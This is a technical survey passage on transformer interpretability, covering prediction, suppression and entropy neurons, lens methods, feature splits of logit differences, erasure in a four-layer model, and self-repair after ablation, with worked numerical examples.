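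| Neuron | Logit effects | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +5 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.25 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −5 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.25 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on 500 tokens, −1 on 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Skew and kurtosis avoid two of the problems with the congruence score. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by a positive constant changes the variance of its effects on the logits, but not their skew or kurtosis. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change skew or kurtosis either.

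High kurtosis doesn't show that the affected tokens are related, since ten unrelated tokens would give the same figure as ten tokens for years. Gurnee and colleagues therefore wrote several hundred tests based on token properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test splits the tokens by one property and measures how much of the variance in the logit effects the split explains. For the idealised prediction neuron, a property that covers only the ten tokens would explain all the variance. A broader property that covers those ten and 40 others would explain about 19%.

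To see where these neurons occur, they calculated skew and kurtosis for every neuron in five models with GPT-2 medium's 24-layer design. The models differed only in their random starting point. For this comparison, they used cosines instead of dot products. In all five models, prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, then the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons near the very end.

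The shared embedding matrix in GPT-2 could have produced the pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one architecture, though all of these models are small by current standards.

Suppression neurons also show that reading a neuron's output weights as tokens is not enough to explain when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress, such as when a year follows for a neuron that lowers the logits of years. The researchers suggest that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them alone.

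This matters for tests like Miller and Neo's, which compare a neuron's activation with the model's predictions. A neuron that suppresses year tokens could pass such a test as a year neuron, because it tends to be active when years are likely. The sign of its output weights shows whether it promotes or suppresses those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also revise the 2022 claim about promoting concepts. In their account, late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts.

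Most neurons are not this easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest examples among "universal" neurons, which fire on much the same inputs in models trained from different starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model met their threshold for universality. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

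A clear reading indicated an important neuron in the knowledge-editing experiments on Qwen3-8B, but not in Konda's elliptic-curve models. Entropy neurons, which act mainly by changing the final divisor, have a fixed reading that is nearly the same for every token.

### Neurons in early layers

Because early neurons often act through later components, their token lists may have little to do with their roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common kind of universal neuron fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These neurons occur mostly in the first two layers. The researchers think they extend the embedding by adding information about the current token that the embedding had no room for. Projecting their output onto the vocabulary treats that information as a prediction of the next token.

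For such neurons, starting from the input can be more informative. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does this for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small. The paper combines several heads that attend broadly and depend little on content into a linear summary of the surrounding text, then looks for neurons that respond to that summary. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The variety of English is a property of the whole passage, and a later layer could use it in many different predictions.

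Other neurons act on attention. Gurnee and colleagues studied one in a GPT-2 medium model, neuron 3594 in layer 4, which affects a head in layer 5. Heads often put most of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. For the median head in this model, the output vector from that marker is about one-nineteenth as long as the average for other tokens, so attending to it nearly switches the head off. When the researchers deleted the neuron's positive activation from the layer 5 head's input alone, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. The neuron acts through the head's query, so multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding would not reveal this effect.

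### Negative activations

A fixed reading has the right signs only when the neuron's activation is positive. With GELU, the activation can fall to about −0.17, so the neuron slightly suppresses the tokens it would otherwise promote, and slightly promotes those it would otherwise suppress. If a neuron's fixed reading for a token is 5, an activation of 3 adds 15 to the token's logit before normalisation, and an activation of −0.17 subtracts 0.85. Small contributions from negative activations could still add up over thousands of neurons.

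The problem is more serious in gated MLPs, because the non-linear part is multiplied by a second reading of the stream, which can have either sign. Suppose a neuron's output weights give +2 for token A and −2 for token B. If the non-linear part is 1.5 and the second reading is −2, the activation is −3, so the neuron lowers A's logit by 6 and raises B's by 6. The tokens at the bottom of the list therefore matter as much as those at the top, and a description based only on the top tokens would get the neuron's effect on this prompt backwards.

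### Directions that change between layers

Both the fixed reading and the logit lens use the token directions of the final layer. At early layers, the lens often gives tokens with no visible connection to the text. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows the lens's top predictions at each layer of Ministral-3-8B for a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in "the city of". At the last position, the early layers give words such as "Nobody" and "Arias". "City" becomes the top prediction at layer 19, and "Paris" replaces it at layer 25.

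The words may be unrelated because the early layers have not yet formed a prediction, or because they represent one along different directions from those in the unembedding. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the latter possibility. For each layer, it fits a map that transforms the stream before the unembedding converts it to logits. One can also pass a neuron's output weights through the map for its layer. Suppose a neuron writes (0, 2, 0), which the unembedding alone converts to +2 for B. If the layer's map swaps the first two entries, the output becomes (2, 0, 0), which the unembedding converts to +2 for A.

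The two readings measure different things. The neuron's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so its direct contribution is +2 for B. For its final effect to be +2 for A, later components would have to add (2, −2, 0) in response. A fitted map therefore approximates the average behaviour of later layers. It may also pick up correlations. If a state usually occurs before a certain word, a map trained to predict the output can learn that connection even if the neuron plays no part in producing the word.

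The choice of training text also affects the map. *Sparse Readout Prism* compares Jacobian lenses, a newer type that averages how the final state responds to small changes in an earlier one. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. Given the same hidden state from a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, an English-fitted lens for Qwen3.5-9B gave "London" and a Chinese-fitted lens gave the Chinese word for London.

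English and Chinese versions of a lens more closely related to the tuned lens disagreed on up to 94% of prompts. So although a fitted lens may correct for directions that change between layers, the words it gives depend partly on the text used to fit it. English words from a middle layer are therefore weak evidence that the model is working in English.

### Splitting a score into features

A list of tokens can also be ambiguous, because one token can have several meanings. The unembedding has a single direction for "bug", whether the word refers to an insect or a software fault. *Sparse Readout Prism* deals with this by splitting each token's direction into learned features.

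The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features and each token can use at most 256. Token A's direction becomes

**t**(A) = **m** + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(A) **f**ᵢ + **q**(A)

where **m** is the average token direction, **f**ᵢ is a feature, *z*ᵢ(A) is how much of it the token uses, and **q**(A) is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. In a difference between two tokens, the average cancels. With **h** as the normalised stream,

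logit A − logit B = Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)] (**f**ᵢ · **h**) + [**q**(A) − **q**(B)] · **h**

The last term is the residual. Reporting it keeps the sum exact and shows how much of the score the features leave unexplained.

Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect" on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The features account for +20.43 and the residual for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects, crashes and debugging. In a sentence about a child watching something tiny and crawling, the features that favour "bug" over "error" concern insects. There the features account for only 6.2 of the 7.7-logit difference, and the residual accounts for nearly a fifth.

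Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the median error before adding the residual was 10% of the true difference, compared with 29% for the best simpler method. The features gave the correct sign in 93% of cases. They were much less reliable when the two logits were close. Among the smallest differences, only 23% of reconstructions had the right sign and an error below half the true value.

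The features carry information about meaning. On a test of ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per meaning identified the intended meaning with 90% accuracy, averaged across meanings. Accuracy was 41% with shuffled training labels and 96% with the full state.

*Sparse Readout Prism* applies the split to whole states and layer outputs, but the algebra would also work for a neuron. Replacing **h** with the neuron's output weights, scaled for the final normalisation, would show which features make up its fixed reading. This could distinguish a neuron that promotes "bug" as an insect from one that promotes it as a fault. It would not help with an early neuron that acts through later heads, because the features still come from the unembedding.

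The set of features is not unique, either. Retraining the Qwen3.5-2B dictionary from different random starts produced similar groups of tokens for the same comparison, but the closest matching feature directions had average cosines of only 0.31 to 0.34 at the larger dictionary size. Two dictionaries can therefore reproduce the same score but divide it differently. The features also overlap, so removing one feature's direction from the final state affects others that point partly the same way. In the Qwen3.5 models, such a removal typically changed the score by 1.3 to 1.7 times the contribution assigned to the feature.

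## Erasure in a four-layer model

A component's large direct logit contribution to a token shows that the component helps the model predict that token only if what it writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. The architecture does not guarantee this. A later component can take the output as input and write its negative, so that the two cancel before they reach the unembedding. Researchers call this erasure.

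Direct contributions still add up correctly when erasure occurs, because the eraser's negative contribution offsets the writer's positive one. The writer's contribution is misleading if interpreted alone.

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the stream in this way, because a model has far more neurons and head dimensions than stream dimensions. Janiak and colleagues looked for a concrete case in GELU-4L. They define erasure in three steps. A component writes its output, other components use it, and then an eraser reads it and writes a negative version. An earlier version of their study included a fourth step, in which later components reuse the cleared direction or the unembedding reads it, but they left that for future work, so their results show that erasure happens but not what the model gains from it.

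### The projection ratio

To track how much of an output **b** remains in a later state **a** of the stream, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (**b** · **b**)

It is 1 if **a** contains as much of **b** as the component originally wrote, 0 if **a** is at right angles to **b**, and negative if **a** points partly the opposite way.

Suppose a head writes **b** = (0, 1, 2), and some layers later the stream is (3, 1, 2). The dot product of the stream with **b** is 5, and **b** · **b** is also 5, so the ratio is 1. Another head then writes (1, −0.8, −1.6), which has a ratio of −4/5 = −0.8. The stream becomes (4, 0.2, 0.4), with a ratio of 0.2. Because the ratios are additive (1 − 0.8 = 0.2), we can say that the second head removed 80% of what the first one wrote.

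The same cancellation appears in the logits. If token B has the direction (0, 1, 0) and the final divisor is 2, the first head contributes 0.5 to B's logit and the second contributes −0.4. The net contribution is 0.1, so measuring only the first head would overstate it by a factor of five.

The ratio can't show where a vector came from. A third component could write along **b** and push the ratio back up to 1, and unrelated outputs could bring it down to 0 by chance. Establishing erasure therefore also requires evidence that the eraser responds to the writer.

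### Following one head through the model

Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples from its training data and measured how much of each component's output remained at every later point. The clearest case of erasure was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), with layers and heads numbered from 0.

The median ratio of the stream to L0H2's output was close to 0 before the head wrote and about 1 just afterwards. It stayed close to 1 through the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

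Six of the eight heads in that layer, numbers 2 to 7, consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, so in the median case they removed about 90.7% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written and left a remainder in the opposite direction. Janiak and colleagues believe most of this variation comes from the position in the text rather than from the prompt.

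L0H2's function is uncertain, but it resembles a head that supplies information about position. Early layers could use this information to set their attention patterns, after which it might only take up space. This would be consistent with the head's output surviving two layers and then disappearing.

### Cutting the path between writer and erasers

The six heads might write the same vector whether or not L0H2 had written anything. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only when computing the vectors that each erasing head averages. They left the attention weights unchanged, and all other components still received L0H2's output.

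With the path cut, the ratio after layer 2's attention heads was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. Each erasing head's median ratio also went close to zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. This is good evidence that the heads respond to L0H2's output, since the intervention changed little else.

The ratio in the patched run fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also take part in the erasure. The study doesn't identify them.

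### Cancellation in the logits

A vector can shrink without much effect on the logits if it was nearly perpendicular to the relevant token directions. Janiak and colleagues therefore also compared direct contributions to the logits. They took 30 samples from the training data and, at every position, used the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions. This gave roughly 30,000 data points.

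The erasing heads' contribution includes only the part of their output that depended on L0H2, calculated as their output in the normal run minus their output with L0H2 removed. The correlation between L0H2's contribution and theirs was −0.702, and the line of best fit had a slope of −0.613. For each logit by which L0H2 appears to favour a token, the erasing heads remove about 0.61 on average.

Isolating the relevant part of the erasing heads' output greatly affected the correlation. When Janiak and colleagues used the whole output in the earlier version, the correlation was only −0.159. They suggest that the heads also do many unrelated things, which obscure the relationship. A researcher who compared the two sets of direct contributions without isolating that part could easily miss the erasure.

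The slope also means that about 39% of L0H2's apparent contribution survives layer 2 on average, although later components may remove more of it. A correlation of −0.702 accounts for about half of the variance, so the cancellation is far from exact on any one prediction. Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2's direct contributions may be "largely artifacts of the downstream erasure", but the figures are better evidence that the contributions are mostly cancelled on average than that they are zero.

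### Four misleading prompts

To show how this could deceive a researcher, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions consistently matched L0H2's output. They chose four and wrote a prompt for each on which the model ranked that token first:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
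| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 makes a sizeable direct contribution to the logit difference in favour of the correct token. On the first prompt, for example, a researcher might conclude that L0H2 had detected the word "top" and was promoting its opposite.

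The researchers then replaced the input to L0H2 with 300 random samples of unrelated text of the same length, and its direct contribution hardly changed. L0H2 favours " bottom" over " top" even when its input has nothing to do with cupboards. They ran the same test on four other heads, chosen because they had the largest direct contributions on their respective prompts. Those contributions changed greatly, as one would expect of heads that use the prompt.

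The swapped-input test shows that L0H2's contribution is not a response to the prompt, but it doesn't show that other components erase it. A head that always raised " bottom" by the same amount would give the same result, even if nothing cancelled its effect on the logits. The evidence for cancellation comes from the projection ratios and the cut path, and the case against L0H2 needs that evidence as well as the swapped-input test.

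L0H2 may still be important despite these results. Its full output is available to the rest of layer 0, to layer 1 and to the heads of layer 2, so removing it could change the prediction through any of them.

### Can MLP layers erase?

All the erasers that Janiak and colleagues identified are attention heads. Their measurements included MLP layers, but the study doesn't demonstrate erasure by one. An MLP layer can still erase a head's output. If the head again writes (0, 1, 2) and normalisation leaves it unchanged, a ReLU neuron with input weights (0, 0.2, 0.4), no bias and output weights (0, −0.8, −1.6) has an activation of 1, so it removes 80% of the output. If the head writes twice as much, the neuron removes twice as much. But if the head writes (0, −1, −2), the activation is zero and the neuron removes nothing, so erasing outputs of both signs takes at least two neurons.

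*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that trained MLP layers do something similar. The researchers studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. Late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the model's top prediction. When the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered the token's logit less. After replacements at layer 23, almost all of the change in later layers' direct contributions came from MLP layers.

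This is causal evidence from a much larger model than GELU-4L, but it concerns a single token's logit rather than the whole output vector. An MLP layer that only made the model less confident in its top prediction would produce the same result without removing the rest of what the attention layer wrote.

Erasure can also be hard to see in a layer's total contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* examined a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that MLP layer compensated most for the loss of the head. Typically, the neuron that compensated most had a negative contribution that became less negative without the head's output, so it had been partly cancelling the head. Yet the layer's total contribution to the correct token was almost always positive.

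The neurons involved also varied from prompt to prompt. No neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of these tokens. A list of "erasure neurons" drawn from a few prompts would therefore be unlikely to hold for others.

### Looking for erasers in the weights

In the example above, the neuron's input and output weights point in exactly opposite directions. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) searched 12 models with gated MLPs and up to 9 billion parameters for neurons whose input and output weights are nearly opposite, which they call depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's input and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few, so late neurons tend to reduce the directions they detect.

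The tendency is mild, as cosines close to −1 were very rare. A gated neuron's weights also don't determine on their own whether it erases a direction or reinforces it. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes against "again", but when that word is only weakly present in the residual stream, the neuron's activation can turn negative, and it then reinforces the word. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations to test what these neurons do.

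Early layers may erase the current token, which a model needs less once it has begun to predict the next one. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that over 80% of the token-detecting neurons in OPT models write against the tokens that activate them. Part of what they reduce is the token's own embedding, so even the first term in the stream's sum may not last. Gerstner and Schütze note that depletion neurons in GPT-2 also occur mostly in earlier layers, unlike those in the gated models.

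In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a different pattern when they compared each whole layer's output with the residual stream it was added to. They used Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths problems. After a few early layers, most layers in the first half of the network had outputs that pointed against the stream. This reversed around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream.

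This looks like the reverse of what Gerstner and Schütze found, but they compare a neuron's output weights with its own input weights, ignoring how often the neuron fires, while Csordás and colleagues compare a layer's total output with everything in the stream. Csordás and colleagues add that if a layer erases one feature and writes another, their measure doesn't detect the new one. It is therefore unsettled where erasure happens in large models, and neither measurement shows which earlier output a layer is removing.

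### Do later components erase what MLP layers write?

Whether an MLP layer's own output persists through later layers matters more for interpreting its direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues warn that the direct contribution of an attention or MLP layer is no longer straightforward to interpret if a later MLP layer will partly undo that layer's output. However, their detailed results on erasure concern attention layers.

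The clearest pattern of writing and removal in larger models involves massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that one or two early blocks (each an attention layer with its MLP layer) write these values, and one or a few late blocks write values of matching size and opposite sign in the same entries. An early block's direct contribution would therefore include a huge vector that the late blocks almost entirely cancel. This resembles L0H2's case on a much larger scale, though the evidence is for whole blocks and doesn't separate the MLP layers from the heads.

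In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the unembedding, while one written in the last third of the network keeps up to eight tenths. Oskin attributes the early losses to the bottom two layers, which erase the input token and store it along directions that the unembedding doesn't use. Later components could also change a direction by adding new material in response to it, so the missing nine tenths were not necessarily all erased.

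These results suggest that the risk of erasure depends on a layer's depth. No component comes after the final MLP layer to erase its output, and only a few layers come after the next-token neurons that Neo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Large. An early MLP layer's direct contribution is much less reliable, but one can check it with the projection ratio that Janiak and colleagues used for L0H2.

### How far the case extends, and what to do about it

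Janiak and colleagues say that they studied only one head in one model. They chose L0H2 because it gave the most interesting results of the components they scanned, and they chose the four tokens because they matched the head's output. The study shows that a large direct contribution can be mostly cancelled and unrelated to the prompt, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

This example of erasure may also depend on the architecture. If L0H2 does carry positional information, a model such as Pythia, which adds no position vector to the residual stream, may have less of it to erase. Later work on larger models suggests that erasure is common, but it mostly uses other measures, so it doesn't directly replicate the GELU-4L result.

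Janiak and colleagues recommend testing across varied prompts, especially ones with different correct next tokens. Suppose a head always raises the logit of " bottom" relative to " top" by 0.5. It appears to help by 0.5 when " bottom" is correct and to hurt by 0.5 when " top" is correct, so its contribution averages zero over an equal mix of the two. A head that used the prompt to favour the correct word by 0.5 each time would average 0.5.

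This works for L0H2 because its output barely depends on the text. It would not detect a component whose erasure depends on the prompt. If a head favours the correct word by 0.5 on every prompt and a later MLP layer always removes 0.35, the head's average direct contribution is still 0.5, although only 0.15 remains. The MLP layers in the Chinchilla model appear to behave roughly like this, since they reduce the logit of whichever token is currently highest.

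For such cases, Janiak and colleagues' other recommendation is more useful: combining DLA with activation patching, a form of ablation that captures a component's total effect. Removing the head's output leaves the MLP layer with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.15 rather than 0.5. But the same small drop could occur without erasure if another head replaced the missing output, which is a form of self-repair. The later components' contributions in the normal run distinguish the two cases, because an eraser's contribution is already negative there, while a backup head's rises only after the ablation.

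## Self-repair and normalisation: why direct and total effects differ

Erasure is one reason a component's direct contribution to a logit can differ from its total effect. When a component is removed, later components can also compensate for part of the lost effect, and the final normalisation rescales what remains in the residual stream. Inferring a component's importance from its direct contribution therefore assumes that later components don't respond to its removal and that the normalisation divisor stays the same.

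If a component contributes *c* to a token's logit, removing it gives

change in logit = −*c* + changes in later components' contributions + effect of the new divisor

Suppose a head contributes 2 logits. After its removal, a later MLP layer's contribution rises from −1 to −0.4, and the smaller normalisation divisor adds 0.3. The logit therefore falls by 1.1 instead of 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda) defines the missing 0.9 as self-repair. Both changes can also be negative, because later components may depend on the head's output. The total effect is then larger than the direct contribution.

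### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that when they removed the heads that normally copy the answer in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could reward redundancy. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that dropout isn't necessary, since their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated for missing layers.

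In one study, researchers used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, with normalisation frozen. They then replaced one layer's output at the final position with its outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, because ablating a layer also removes input that later layers use. But the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers.

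In McGrath and colleagues' examples, most later attention layers hardly changed after an ablation, but the contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers also erased less, as described in the previous section. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, and MLP layers for more of the response to late ones.

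At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to direct effects explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit it restored. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, an attention layer with a direct contribution of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6, and would rank below an uncompensated layer with a contribution of 1. Early layers instead had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

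### Direct and total effects in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B, which is ten times the size of McGrath and colleagues' model. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured how much each component raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of A, B, C and D.

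The model has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers. Just 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of all positive direct contributions, averaged over 128 prompts. The researchers then replaced each of the 45 outputs with its value on a prompt with a different correct answer. The resulting total effects tracked the direct ones "only somewhat".

The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain. They suggested that later components might weaken logits that are too strong, but also that mixing activations from two prompts or freezing the normalisation might have distorted the comparison. Head 18 in layer 24, however, had a total effect far above its direct effect. It moves information that later heads use to find the correct letter, so most of its effect passes through them.

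Replacing all 45 outputs together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Direct contributions therefore identified a good set of final components, even though they poorly predicted the effect of removing any one component.

### Self-repair of individual heads

Because removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes.

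The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. When the head was removed, the correct token's logit fell by nearly the head's whole direct contribution on some tokens and rose on others. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor predictor of its self-repair on any particular prompt.

Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia's parallel design, no head or neuron comes after them, so only the final normalisation could be responsible. For such a head, with S and S′ as the divisors before and after the ablation,

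change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

The logits here are relative to the vocabulary average. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

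Removing a head's output usually shrinks the divisor, because the output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream, and the stream is shorter without it. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zero.

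On average across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and they advise treating it as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement. They also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct contribution and normalisation restores 30%, normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

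The figure also depends on measuring a single token's logit, since a new divisor affects the difference between two close logits much less. In the example above, if a second token has a logit of 14, to which the head contributes nothing, rescaling raises it to 14.28. Removing the head therefore reduces the correct token's lead from 1 to 0.51, and this drop of 0.49 is almost exactly the head's direct contribution.

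### A few neurons among many

The rest of the self-repair came from later heads and MLP layers. A few neurons often compensated strongly. For one late head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for 10% of the head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. Many of the strongly compensating neurons were erasing neurons like those in Pythia-160M.

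Adding up only the neurons that compensate most for such an ablation can overstate how much the whole layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the final layer's neurons barely respond, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel. If the top five neurons restore 0.6 logits and the others together remove 0.2, the layer restores 0.4.

### Backups or standing counterweights?

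A single ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a component detects a failure and switches on, as the term "self-repair" suggests. A component that always counteracts another in proportion to the other's output would also change its contribution when that output was removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying activations in steps. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved the activations of these core neurons from their normal values (a setting of 1), through the midpoint between their values on the two paired statements (0), to their values on the opposite statement (−1).

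They then measured how much a later neuron contributed to the correct verdict at each setting, by swapping its activation for its value on the paired statement. Within this range, the results were close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × setting

Here *own* is the contribution when the core neurons carry no true/false signal, and γ is a fixed slope. When γ is negative, the researchers call the later neuron a counterweight.

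For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B, *own* is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40. The neuron opposes the correct verdict by 0.79 logits in the normal run, by 0.39 when the core signal is removed, and hardly at all when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore recovers 0.40 logits, but only because the neuron opposes the correct verdict less. For an earlier Mistral neuron, the values are about +0.095 and −0.093, which nearly cancel in the normal run. An ablation would make this neuron look like a dormant backup that had just switched on, although it was already responding to the core neurons in the normal run.

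Of 81 later neurons and similar directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two settings in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The untuned versions of the models behaved the same way. In GPT-2 small, on the task where researchers first found backup heads, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights.

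These results give a plausible reason for the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. Replacing an activation with zero, an average or its value on another prompt changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, so even a perfectly regular response would look irregular. Ahmad and colleagues also claim that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. In the four larger models, they tested only one task and chose directions whose weights matched words for truth or falsity, so the high proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

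Their results also seem to conflict with the earlier estimate for normalisation. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution for the three neurons they checked. But they swapped activations instead of deleting them, which leaves an output of comparable or greater size in the stream. They accept that deletion reduces the stream's norm and that researchers who delete components must control for this.

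Other evidence suggests that components partly cancel one another's outputs in ordinary forward passes too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two outputs were equally long, the later layer would remove about a fifth of the earlier layer's output.

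In the experiments, changing the strength of a layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. The next layer corrected some directions more than others, and reinforced a smaller group. Removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the correction that opposes it, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair in GPT-2, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be its only source. Patrawala and colleagues' result also means that tests on GPT-2 may understate how much of a layer's direct contribution the next layer removes in newer models.

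### Entropy neurons

The divisor can also change in normal forward passes, without ablation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies how entropy neurons, which have unusually large output weights, cause such changes. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is uncertain.

When the 768 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream are ranked by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, the response is close to zero for roughly the last dozen. Entropy neurons in the final MLP layer write almost entirely in these directions. Their output makes the stream longer, which increases the divisor in the final layer normalisation and moves all the logits closer together.

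A small example shows the effect. Let token A have the direction (1, 0, 0) and token B the direction (0, 1, 0), so that the unembedding ignores the third entry. The model uses RMSNorm, and the neuron writes (0, 0, 6):

| | Final stream | Divisor | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (5, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| With the neuron | (5, 1, 7) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

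The neuron contributes nothing directly to either logit, yet both logits are 40% smaller when it fires. If A and B are the only tokens in the vocabulary, A's probability falls from 79% to 69%, though A remains the top prediction.

To test whether real neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of final-layer neurons with their averages, using 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) twice, once with LayerNorm recomputed and once with its divisor frozen at the original value. No heads or MLP layers come after these neurons, so any difference between the two measurements must come from the divisor.

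In the example above, removing the neuron with the divisor frozen at 5 changes nothing, while recomputing the divisor raises A's logit from 1.00 to 1.67. The real results followed the same pattern but were less extreme. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect with LayerNorm frozen was well below the total effect, and for some only a small fraction of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the mechanism isn't limited to GPT-2.

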